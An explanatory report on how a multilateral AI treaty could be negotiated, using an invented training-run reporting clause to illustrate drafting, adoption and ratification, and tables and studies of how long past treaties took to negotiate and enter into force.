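# Negotiating an AI treaty: process, choice of forum and timelines

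## How a multilateral treaty is negotiated

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states that binds them under international law. States have used such treaties to ban weapons, curb pollution and run the international post, and a binding global agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would also be one. Its title would make little legal difference. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a binding text may be called a treaty, convention, agreement or protocol, though states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to bind themselves. Most of the rules on how states conclude treaties are in a 1969 treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

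As of early December 2026, a global AI treaty is only a proposal, and no body has a mandate to negotiate one. Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN framework convention in September (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, the UN Secretary-General called on states to develop such a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The United States is opposed, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that it rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

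The UN has no standard procedure for making a treaty. In the *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), the UN Secretary-General reviewed some 200 multilateral treaties and found only one safe generalisation, which is that the work nearly always goes through several stages, starting with a small group of officials or experts and ending with a body that represents most of the potential parties. Some specialised organisations have more regular procedures. The International Labour Organization (ILO) normally takes a labour convention through two annual conferences, in up to 30 months. Wood (2019), in *The Negotiation of Multilateral Treaties at the United Nations*, gives a negotiator's view and stresses that each negotiation is different. The usual order of stages is only a guide, since stages overlap and governments sometimes go back to an earlier one.

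### From a problem to a mandate

The first step is agenda-setting, which means persuading governments that a problem needs a treaty. Almost anyone can do this, including governments, UN secretariats, expert groups and campaigning organisations. The United Nations review attaches no particular significance to where a proposal comes from. Evidence of harm seems to matter more. The Global Health Centre (2021) traces the Minamata Convention on mercury to findings about methylmercury's effects on the developing brain, and other environmental treaties to scandals that drew international press coverage.

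Most proposals can fail at this point without a veto, because they don't attract sponsors. Governments may also settle for a declaration. The General Assembly has often adopted a declaration before a treaty, either to improve matters sooner or to try out principles in practice. For example, it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the two binding human rights covenants in 1966.

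To see what happens to a proposal next, suppose a government worries that a company abroad could build a dangerously capable AI model without other countries knowing. Its minister suggests in a speech that states tell each other about large training runs, the long computations that produce such models. The proposal is still only one sentence, with no numbers and no legal form.

The next step is a negotiating mandate, the decision that starts talks and sets out what the negotiators must produce and by when, who takes part, and which rules apply. It can be a General Assembly resolution, a decision by the parties to an existing treaty, or a joint statement by a group of willing states. In the ILO, the Governing Body takes a small, definite formal step by putting an item on the conference agenda. The General Assembly tends to start more tentatively, and according to the United Nations review,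 its support may grow or fade between sessions as reports come in. The same review suggests that organisations that study a subject properly before committing are less likely to begin treaties they later abandon.

Governments that lack a negotiating mandate can discuss a subject for years without negotiating anything. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the consensus-based forum in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons. In November 2026 its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on them (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

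A mandate also settles questions of substance, sometimes before many delegations have noticed. Suppose the invented mandate calls for "a legally binding instrument on the safety of civilian frontier AI", where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Legally binding" rules out a code of conduct, and "civilian" excludes military training runs before anyone has drafted a line about reporting.

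### From a first draft to an adopted text

Negotiators then need a draft to work from. A government or an outside organisation may have one ready before talks begin; otherwise the secretariat, an expert member or the presiding officer can write one. A draft that the presiding officer puts forward as the basis for talks is called a chair's text. The ILO tests precise wording on governments at the start, while the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which harmonises rules for cross-border legal disputes, usually waits until its experts' second meeting to avoid closing off options too early. Talks can stall at this stage if delegations submit rival drafts and will not accept any of them as the starting point.

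In the invented negotiation the chair proposes:

> Each Party shall report to the Secretariat any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 30 days before the run begins.

A party is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The Secretariat would be the treaty's permanent office. Operations are the calculations a computer performs, and the number of them is a common measure of the size of a training run. 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

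Delegates now go through the draft article by article, which they call a reading, and propose changes. Square brackets mark any wording that they have not agreed. Allan and Chasek, in *Texts*, describe how confusing this looks to a newcomer: a document on a screen, full of brackets, and a room of officials arguing over "should" and "shall". The argument has a point, because "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" only a recommendation. After the first reading the clause looks like this:

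> Each Party [shall] [should] [, subject to its national security interests,] report to [the Secretariat] [all other Parties] any training run that uses more than [10²⁵] [10²⁶] operations, [at least 30 days before the run begins] [within 90 days after the run ends].

States that are home to large AI developers have asked for "should", the security exception and reports after the fact. States without such developers want early warning and the lower threshold, which would cover more training runs. The five open points have two options each, so the text contains 32 possible clauses, some of them nearly worthless. A delegation that dislikes the idea can also ask for brackets around the entire sentence.

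Delegates settle most bracketed text outside the main hall. When a group is too large for sensitive bargaining, it sets up small formal or informal groups that report back to it. On political subjects such as disarmament, the United Nations review describes agreement building slowly over separate sessions, none long enough to complete it, with delegates resuming each question where they left off. Governments may send written comments between sessions. A drafting committee tidies the wording and checks that the language versions match; treaties that the General Assembly adopts have typically been authentic in six languages. The committee may have little power over content. At the conference that produced the modern law of the sea, for example, the rules expressly barred it from reopening substance. Drift is the usual danger in this phase: time or money runs out, governments change their instructions,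 or a few delegations keep their brackets in place from one session to the next.

The last brackets tend to depend on one another. One government will accept "shall" only if it knows the threshold, and another will discuss the threshold only if it knows when reports are due. The chair often gathers the remaining disputes into a final package, which delegations accept or refuse as a whole. In the example, the states with large developers accept a duty and give up their security exception, which matters less to them because the mandate already excludes military models. In return, they no longer have to report before a run starts. The threshold figure moves to an annex, as in UN environmental treaties, because parties can amend an annex more easily than the treaty itself and faster computers would soon make the figure obsolete. Such a package is fragile because a government that reopens one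 concession gives the others a reason to withdraw theirs.

The clause that survives reads:

> Each Party shall report to the Secretariat any training run that exceeds the threshold in Annex A, within 30 days after the run begins.

The minister who first raised the idea gets a binding duty but loses the advance warning.

Adoption fixes this final text but does not yet bind anyone. By default, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text. An international conference instead adopts by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences choose another. Some require delegates to exhaust every effort at consensus before they vote, and some allow no vote at all. Consensus means that no participant formally objects, so a single objection can stop adoption even after years of work.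 Under the two-thirds rule, opponents need more than a third of the votes to block adoption.

### From an adopted text to binding law

After a treaty is adopted, the work moves from the conference to national capitals, and signature usually comes first. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without further papers. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state authorises them to act for it. States can agree that signature alone will bind them. If they have agreed that ratification is also required, signature mainly shows an intention to join. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention still requires the signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not become a party. If an AI treaty required reports, for example, a state that had signed but not ratified it would not yet have to file them.

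Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, usually after domestic approval. Who gives that approval varies. *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) lists parliament, a senate, the crown, the head of state or government, or some combination of these for accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but needs no earlier signature. The reporting clause would create a practical difficulty at this stage, because companies carry out most large training runs and the treaty binds only states. A government would need a domestic law requiring companies to report to it before it could report to anyone else. Lacking such a law would not excuse a failure to report, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars states from invoking internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

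Treaties often stall quietly at this point. A parliament may vote no, but a new government may also lose interest, or nobody may schedule the debate. The United Nations review records growing concern about slow ratification and about treaties that never take effect. It explains this partly by noting that a text can win the required majority at a conference without being acceptable to many of the states that would have to ratify it. The organisation that produced the treaty can urge its members to ratify but generally plays no part in their decisions. One way to bring in reluctant states is to let them attach reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for the state making them. But unless the invented treaty prohibited reservations to the reporting clause, a government might try to ratify everything except the duty to report, and other states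 would then have to argue that this defeats the treaty's purpose.

A treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. The text normally sets the conditions for this, often a number of ratifications followed by a waiting period. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states met the conditions for the recent agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 September 2025, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. If the text sets no conditions, every negotiating state must consent first, which gives each of them a veto. Negotiators can also give particular states a veto by requiring their ratification, as they did in the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is still not in force.

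For an AI treaty, requiring too few ratifications for entry into force may be as serious a problem as requiring too many. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that does not consent to it. If the threshold were low and the countries with the largest developers stayed out, the reporting clause could be in force and produce no reports on the training runs that prompted it.

### Two clocks

How long a treaty takes can reasonably be measured in two ways. Negotiation time runs from the first formal session under a mandate to the adoption of the text. Time to force runs from the same session to the day the treaty binds its first parties.

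A treaty's negotiation time and its time to force can differ greatly. The conference for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened on 26 March 1968 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, a negotiation time of about 14 months. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, almost 12 years after the conference opened. Someone could cite the first figure to show that treaties are quick, or the second to show that they are hopelessly slow. Comparing one treaty's negotiation time with another's time to force mostly reflects the difference between the two measures.

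The delays also have different causes and remedies. Negotiation time depends largely on the delegates and their rules, and a firm deadline or a vote may shorten it. The remaining wait depends on governments and legislatures at home. A lower ratification threshold can shorten that wait, and provisional application lets states agree to apply a treaty before it is formally in force. Some measures improve one delay but worsen the other. According to the United Nations review, the consensus rule in the UN's work on outer space may partly explain why the length of negotiations is so unpredictable, but it also appears to speed up national acceptance afterwards.

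Neither figure includes the time before the first formal session. The negotiations in Vienna took only 14 months partly because delegates started from a finished draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that had begun work on the law of treaties in 1949. For an AI treaty, both figures will leave out the time governments spend arguing about whether to negotiate at all.

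### Four early choices

Four choices that governments make at or near the start of a negotiation determine much of what follows. One is the mandate, which sets the scope of the talks and whether the result will be binding.

States also choose a forum, the body or conference where they negotiate. They can use an existing UN body, or a group of willing states can convene a separate process outside it. The major powers can also agree on a text among themselves and invite others to join later. The forum largely determines which states take part, and it often sets the decision rule. For example, states that take a subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accept that decisions there are made by consensus.

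Where the decision rule is still open, it is worth contesting separately. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution was not a treaty and did not propose one, but the vote shows how the rule can change the outcome. The 79 votes were 58% of those cast for or against, enough for a simple majority but well short of the two-thirds that a treaty conference needs by default. Under consensus, any one of the 57 opponents could have blocked the resolution.

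The remaining choice is who writes the first draft. In the invented negotiation, the chair's first draft included the word "shall" and the figure 10²⁶, so delegations that wanted something weaker had to ask for it and offer something in exchange. If the chair had started with "should", the delegations that wanted "shall" would have had to make the concession.

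## How long treaties have taken

Most negotiations that produce a treaty do so within about four years. The table below covers 19 agreements, from the Partial Test Ban of 1963 to the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025. The median negotiation time is 2.6 years. The median time to entry into force is 4.5 years, based on the 15 agreements for which the table lists an entry into force.

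Choosing a starting date takes some judgement, because some processes had no clear first session under a mandate. Groups of willing states negotiated the Mine Ban and Cluster Munitions conventions outside the UN, so those timelines start when the participants first met to discuss a draft. A standing disarmament committee in Geneva negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention alongside many other subjects, so those timelines start when a government submitted the first draft.

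| Agreement | First session | Adopted | In force | Negotiation time (years) | Time to force (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests above ground and under water) | Oct 1958 | Jul 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Jul 1966 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
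| Biological Weapons Convention | Jul 1969 | Dec 1971 | Mar 1975 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Dec 1973 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| UN climate convention | Feb 1991 | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Sep 1992 | Apr 1997 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests) | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | not in force | 2.6 | at least 32.9 |
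| Mine Ban Convention | Feb 1997 | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rome Statute (International Criminal Court) | Mar 1996 | Jul 1998 | Jul 2002 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | May 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Jul 2010 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | May 2012 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Mar 2017 | Jul 2017 | Jan 2021 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
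| High seas agreement (marine life) | Sep 2018 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Apr 2022 | May 2024 | – | 2.1 | – |
| UN cybercrime convention | Feb 2022 | Dec 2024 | – | 2.8 | – |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Feb 2022 | May 2025 | – | 3.2 | – |

The dashes mark the three newest agreements, which governments have had less than three years to ratify. Leaving them and the Comprehensive Test Ban out of the median time to entry into force makes little difference. Even if all four took longer than any other treaty in the table, the median would only rise from 4.5 to 4.9 years.

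Eleven of the 19 negotiations lasted between one and 3.6 years, and four took less than a year. The average, 3.1 years, is higher than the median mainly because the negotiations on chemical weapons and the law of the sea took so long. People who say that treaty-making takes decades tend to be thinking of those two.

A treaty that is negotiated quickly can still take years to enter into force. States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 102 days, the shortest time in the table, and then needed three and a half years to bring it into force. The Partial Test Ban took almost five years to negotiate and then 11 weeks to enter into force. It needed only three ratifications, from the governments that had negotiated it. Across the 15 treaties with dates for both steps, the median wait between adoption and entry into force was 1.9 years.

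### How the starting date changes the answer

How long the Partial Test Ban took to negotiate depends on whether the count starts in 1958 or 1963. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, describes a conference of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union that opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and adjourned in January 1962 without a text. The three governments met again in Moscow on 15 July 1963, left underground tests out of the ban, and finished within 10 days.

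According to the same history, the whole effort took more than eight years, since the Soviet Union had proposed an end to testing in May 1955. Delcoigne, writing in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin on the treaty's tenth anniversary, mentions works that describe 17 years of negotiations. The treaty can therefore be said to have taken ten days, 4.7 years, more than eight years or 17 years. The figure of 4.7 years seems the fairest for negotiation time, because the Moscow meeting settled questions that the Geneva conference had already spent years narrowing down.

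The Outer Space Treaty looks fast partly for a similar reason. The five months in the table cover only the end of a longer process. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, date the decisive session of the UN's legal subcommittee on space to 12 July 1966 and the General Assembly's endorsement to 19 December. But the subcommittee had been discussing basic principles since 1962, and the Assembly had adopted a declaration of them in 1963. Delegates in 1966 also had two complete drafts to work from, one American and one Soviet. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, according to UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs.

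The time recorded for a treaty can also leave out earlier failed talks. The figure of 2.6 years for the Comprehensive Test Ban counts only from January 1994 and excludes an earlier attempt. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, records that the same three powers had resumed talks on such a treaty in October 1977, and that the United States announced in 1982 that it would not return to them.

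The start dates in other rows can also be disputed. *New Law for the High Seas* (2022) dates the start of serious work on the high seas treaty to 4 September 2018, when the conference opened under a General Assembly mandate to write a binding text. A preparatory committee had met from March 2016, and counting from then gives 7.2 years instead of 4.8. For chemical weapons, the negotiators received a fuller drafting mandate in 1984, and counting from then reduces the total from 12.5 years to about 8.5.

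The end date of a negotiation is less of a problem, though it can also vary a little. The Geneva committee finished work on the Biological Weapons Convention on 28 September 1971, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The General Assembly approved it on 16 December by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)* dates that treaty's adoption to 12 June 1968 and its signature to 1 July.

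These choices have little effect on the median. Counting the Partial Test Ban negotiation from July 1963 would lower the median from 2.6 to 2.4 years. Using the later start for chemical weapons or the earlier one for the high seas would not change it, because both negotiations would still be well above the median. Individual rows are less reliable than the median, which matters most when one is cited as a precedent.

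### The negotiations that have not finished

The table includes only agreements with an adopted text, so estimating how long treaties take from it introduces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that made it through. The table leaves out negotiations that failed or are still going, which are often the long ones.

Four unfinished cases give some idea of the size of the problem:

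| Talks | Started | Position | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on fissile material for nuclear weapons | Aug 1998 | stalled | at least 28.3 |
| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | Jan 1995 | ended in 2001 without a protocol | at least 6.6 |
| Plastics treaty | Nov 2022 | no agreed text | at least 4.0 |
| Autonomous weapons | Nov 2017 | expert talks without a negotiating mandate | at least 9.1 |

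An average can't include these negotiations, because their final lengths are unknown. Entering the autonomous weapons talks as 9.1 years would treat them as if they had ended this week. Dropping the row would be worse, because it would exclude a case for being slow.

The median avoids this problem because it requires knowing only which side of the middle each case falls on. All four unfinished talks have already lasted longer than the typical successful one, so they belong on the long side whatever their eventual length. Including them brings the total to 23 cases, and the median is the twelfth in order, at 2.8 years, up from 2.6.

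This shortcut works only because the unfinished talks are old. Talks that started last year could still end up on either side. Statisticians handle such cases by working forward in steps. At each length, they take only the negotiations known to have lasted that long and calculate the share that finished soon afterwards. A one-year-old negotiation counts in the early steps but not the later ones, because nobody knows yet how long it will last.

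Two of the rows are debatable. For fissile material, the Conference on Disarmament, a standing Geneva body of about 65 states, set up a negotiating committee in August 1998 that met for only a few weeks. The Conference has spent most of the 28 years since then deadlocked over whether to negotiate. The autonomous weapons talks have never had a negotiating mandate, so strictly speaking negotiations have not started. Removing both rows lowers the median from 2.8 to 2.7 years.

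The same exercise gives only an upper limit on the median time to entry into force. If none of the four unfinished talks ever produces a treaty that takes effect, and the Comprehensive Test Ban and the three newest agreements never take effect, the median would be 6.3 years, compared with 4.5 years for the treaties that have taken effect.

Including the four unfinished talks raises the median only from 2.6 to 2.8 years, mostly because the list has so few failures. The small increase therefore doesn't show that survivorship bias hardly matters. With ten unfinished talks instead of four, all of them already longer than 3.6 years, the median would be 3.6. With 19, one for each success, it would be more than 12.5 years, or there would be no meaningful median if the failures were permanent. No complete register of failed treaty negotiations exists to show which of these cases is closest to the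 truth, and even a complete one would omit proposals that never gained a mandate.

Two to four years is a reasonable expectation for a negotiation that succeeds, but the 2.6-year median gives no information about how likely a negotiation is to succeed.

### Two other attempts to measure it

A 2010 survey by James Love for Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, found a similar range for a different set of agreements. At the time, some governments wanted a binding treaty on copyright exceptions for people with disabilities. The United States preferred a non-binding recommendation, partly on the grounds that treaties take very long to negotiate, ratify and implement. Love responded to the point about negotiation by looking up how long negotiators had spent on the text of earlier agreements.

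Negotiations generally took less than four years, and in many cases less than two. Of the 16 that Love listed, two took less than a year, seven took one to two years, four took two to three, and three took three to four. The list runs from the Paris Convention on industrial property, adopted in 1883, to a 2008 WHO strategy.

However, five of the 16 entries are not treaties, including the only two that took less than a year, a set of model provisions and a declaration by trade ministers. Of the 11 treaties, five took one to two years, three took two to three years, and three took longer. Their median of two to three years is still quick, and close to the median for the weapons and environmental agreements above.

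Love's figures also depend on late starting points. Love lists the Patent Law Treaty of 2000 as taking about two years or less, counting from 1998, when a new committee took it up. But the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) first proposed the treaty in 1983, and experts worked on a more ambitious version from 1984 to 1990 before that effort stalled. Love puts TRIPS, the main world trade agreement on intellectual property, in the band of three to four years. Yet by Love's own account, governments settled its scope in April 1989, began negotiating the text and finished in December 1993, more than four and a half years later.

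Love acknowledges two important limits of the survey, which covers only the time spent on the text and only negotiations that succeeded. Two WIPO copyright treaties took less than two years to negotiate and then more than five to enter into force, and the European Union ratified them only in December 2009, 13 years after their adoption. The delay was less serious than it sounds, because governments can act on a treaty before it binds them. The United States passed legislation to implement these two in 1998, and the EU did so in 2001.

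Love listed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as still under negotiation. Negotiators completed the text later in 2010, but the European Parliament rejected it in 2012 and it has never entered into force. A survey that covered only the negotiation of texts would count it as a success that took about two and a half years.

The Marrakesh Treaty, which prompted the survey, is a fair test of it. An expert first proposed such a treaty in 1985. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay submitted a draft in May 2009, and supporters hoped for a final conference in early 2012. States adopted the treaty in June 2013, just over four years after the draft appeared, and it took effect in September 2016. Love's range was roughly right, if a little optimistic.

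The political scientists Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that researchers knew very little about what happens during such negotiations. They introduced a dataset on 170 agreements across several subjects, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test possible explanations for the length of talks.

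A sample of that size is much better than 19 famous treaties or 16 entries chosen to answer an argument, because it doesn't favor cases that people already know. But each entry is still an agreement, so the sample leaves out negotiations that never produced one. Adding more agreements would make the figure for successful negotiations more precise, but it wouldn't correct for the missing failures.

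### Whether treaty-making has slowed down

The agreements in the table span six decades, and the older ones may be a poor guide to what governments can manage now. Kravik, a treaty lawyer at the Norwegian foreign ministry, argues that they are in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (2021). Kravik looked at recent attempts to make treaties open to all states and found that governments still regularly seek them but increasingly fail to get them.

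The number of new multilateral treaties has fallen since the early 2000s, but a series of failed attempts is more persuasive evidence. At the time of writing, the General Assembly's legal committee had not concluded a treaty since the convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, although India had submitted a draft for a broader terrorism convention in 2000. Governments consulted for four years on a mechanism to improve compliance with the laws of war and gave up in 2015. They could not even agree on a plan of work on the treatment of wartime detainees.

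Space law has followed a similar course. States concluded five space treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, but the last never gained general acceptance. Since then they have mostly produced guidelines, and a draft treaty on weapons in space that Russia and China submitted in 2008 has not led to an agreement. Several of these cases could be added to the list of unfinished talks above, which would raise its median.

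Kravik gives some weight to saturation, meaning that treaties already cover much of what states want to regulate. But in Kravik's view, the main explanation is that the traditional great powers can no longer agree on new binding rules as the relative influence of the United States and its allies declines. Kravik expects new treaties with real regulatory effect to be rare until competition between these powers ends or settles down.

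The law of the sea is the exception, and Kravik gives three reasons. States everywhere accept its basic principles. Rights and duties are spread fairly evenly, which lets less powerful states work together to move talks forward when a great power objects. Negotiators have also avoided forums that can decide only by consensus.

Even so, this exception concerns whether states reach agreement, not how quickly they do. The negotiations for the original Law of the Sea Convention and the recent high seas agreement were two of the three slowest in the table. If an AI treaty followed the same pattern, its supporters could reasonably hope that states would agree on a text, but perhaps not quickly.

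Other lawyers are more optimistic about the same record. Friedman (2021, *Most Interesting 2021*), who worked on seabed mining at the Pew Charitable Trusts, praised Kravik's article but thought its title was wrong, because the article describes governments that keep making law despite great-power rivalry. Israel (2014, *Treaty Stasis*) had already argued that a shift from multilateral treaties to bilateral and non-binding arrangements can be a normal sign that a legal framework is working. On this view, a field with good treaties should need fewer new ones.

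Israel's argument is a sound objection to counting treaties, but it is much weaker against Kravik's list of failures, because in those cases governments wanted new rules and did not get them. Saturation cannot explain why a draft is still pending after two decades.

The table offers a partial check on Kravik. The 11 agreements adopted before 2001 took a median of 2.4 years to negotiate, and the eight adopted since then took a median of 2.8. With so few cases, that difference means very little. Successful negotiations don't seem to have become much longer. If treaty-making has stagnated, the stagnation is mainly in talks that never finish and treaties that important states decline to join, which the length of completed negotiations doesn't measure.

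Events since 2021 only partly fit Kravik's argument. States have adopted agreements on the high seas, cybercrime and pandemics, which is more than one might expect from the word "stagnation". But the high seas agreement falls under Kravik's exception, and the other WHO members adopted the pandemic agreement four months after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the organization. Kravik's account would predict an agreement without one of the leading powers.

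### What delays ratification

Governments vary a great deal in how long they take to join a treaty once a text exists. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) studied this for disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. It used duration models, which analyse the time until an event and can include states that have not yet ratified. This avoids the survivorship problem at the ratification stage, but the study still leaves out negotiations that never produced a treaty.

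They examined how "legalised" each treaty was. Legalisation has three parts. Obligation is how firmly the treaty binds its parties. Precision is how exactly it sets out what they must do. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party, such as an international body, to interpret or apply the rules.

States were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation, but faster to join those with high precision and delegation to an outside authority. The result for obligation is easy to understand, since governments hesitate to bind themselves. The other two are more surprising, but a possible reason is that a government can judge in advance what a precise duty will require, and may be readier to accept limits on its weapons if an independent body will check its neighbours.

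Rivalries between states also slowed ratification. There was only statistically weak evidence that membership of alliances speeded it up.

These are associations and may have other explanations. For example, negotiators may write precise rules only when governments already broadly agree, and that agreement would then explain both the precision and the quick ratification. Still, the findings matter for drafting choices like those in the invented reporting clause. Changing "should" to "shall" would raise the level of obligation and might delay ratification, while an exact threshold and a secretariat with real authority might speed it up. A vague text that negotiators can agree on quickly may therefore save less time overall than it seems to. Drafters have less control over the effect of rivalry, and the states with the most advanced AI developers include some of the world's main rivals.

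## What makes negotiations longer or shorter

Negotiations on the treaties in the table lasted from a few months to more than 12 years. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain these differences statistically. Much of their work is on trade, where governments have signed hundreds of fairly similar agreements. These are easier to compare, but some of the most precise results may not apply to a treaty on AI.

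### The number and variety of countries

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced each set of talks and the day they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

They then used a Cox hazard model. A hazard model estimates the chance that ongoing talks will finish in the next short interval, and how much each feature of the talks raises or lowers it. In the Cox version, each feature multiplies that chance by a factor that stays the same over time, however the underlying chance changes.

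Negotiations among more countries took longer. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of countries was −0.642, so doubling the number multiplies the chance of finishing at any given moment by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. Talks between countries in different regions were about half as likely to finish at any given moment as talks within one region (a coefficient of −0.687). Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, but the evidence for these effects was weaker. Population made no measurable difference.

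All 88 agreements were eventually signed, so this sample has the same survivorship problem as the table of treaty durations. If large groups also fail to reach agreement more often, the true effect of group size is bigger than the estimate.

However, the estimate does not extend well to the whole UN. The formula gives 193 countries about a twentieth of the chance it gives two. Yet nearly every state took part in the Paris Agreement talks, which lasted only about 15 months longer than the average trade deal in the sample. One likely reason is that states in large conferences bargain in groups. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) describes informal talks in which a few coalitions settled the final text of the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. The number of separate positions probably matters more than the number of delegations.

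Moser and Rose also point to the global trade rounds. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months, while the round that ended in 1994 had 123 and took 91 months. The pattern is less regular than they suggest, since a round with 38 participants took seven months in 1950–51 and one with 26 took 16 months a few years later. The later rounds also covered many more subjects, so the extra participants can't explain all of the extra time.

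### How much is new

The content of a deal also affects how long negotiations take. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) covers 198 trade negotiations since 1990. India and Sri Lanka signed after 26 days, while Australia and South Korea needed almost 14 years. For each deal, the paper compares 152 possible provisions with the countries' earlier agreements to calculate what share of the commitments would be new.

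In a later version of the analysis, a rise of ten percentage points in that share went with about 279 more days of talks, but only among democracies. The proposed explanation is that voters can punish leaders for unfamiliar commitments, so leaders ask for exceptions, which take time to negotiate. New commitments on services, investment and intellectual property caused the most delay.

The results on starting positions are less secure. In the 2016 version, the distance between countries' usual treaty terms affected whether they began talks but not how long the talks lasted. In the later version, it affected both, though the effect on length was modest. Talks between countries whose usual terms had nothing in common lasted about 145 days longer than talks between an average pair.

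### Evidence from outside trade

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements from different fields. Bargaining lasted twice as long for agreements with no set expiry as for those that would expire after a set period or were otherwise short-term.

The proposed mechanism is that every clause matters more when an agreement will last longer. Suppose a disputed clause is worth $10 million a year to one government. Ignoring inflation and interest, winning it is worth $50 million in a five-year agreement and $500 million in a 50-year one. Holding out for another year means another year without the agreement in both cases, so it makes sense for the government to hold out longer over the 50-year agreement.

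This is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, since governments may choose short agreements for simple or uncontroversial matters. It is also in some tension with the trade data, in which Lechner and Wüthrich found that escape clauses, which let a country suspend a commitment in hard times, shortened talks. These clauses can help an agreement survive, so the same logic might suggest that they would lengthen talks.

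One drawback of an expiry date is that governments have to negotiate again if they want the agreement to continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties removed the need for further renewals by extending it indefinitely.

Simonelli found that, in the 168 agreements mentioned earlier, talks on security agreements took longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, while talks on other agreements were shorter. A plausible reason is that governments welcome an organisation's technical preparation on matters such as health or pollution, but want to keep control of anything that affects their defence. Organisations may also step in on security mainly when governments are already stuck.

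### Two treaties five months after Chernobyl

None of these studies measures the effect of a crisis, though people who hope for a quick treaty often expect a crisis to prompt it. The best example of this happening is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them and the other setting rules for emergency assistance.

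The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear power, organised the work. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's governing board called for the drafts on 21 May. Experts from 62 states, chaired by a Dutch ambassador, met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. The IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September.

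The negotiations took 67 days, less than for any agreement in the table. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, 98 days after the first session. It needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing.

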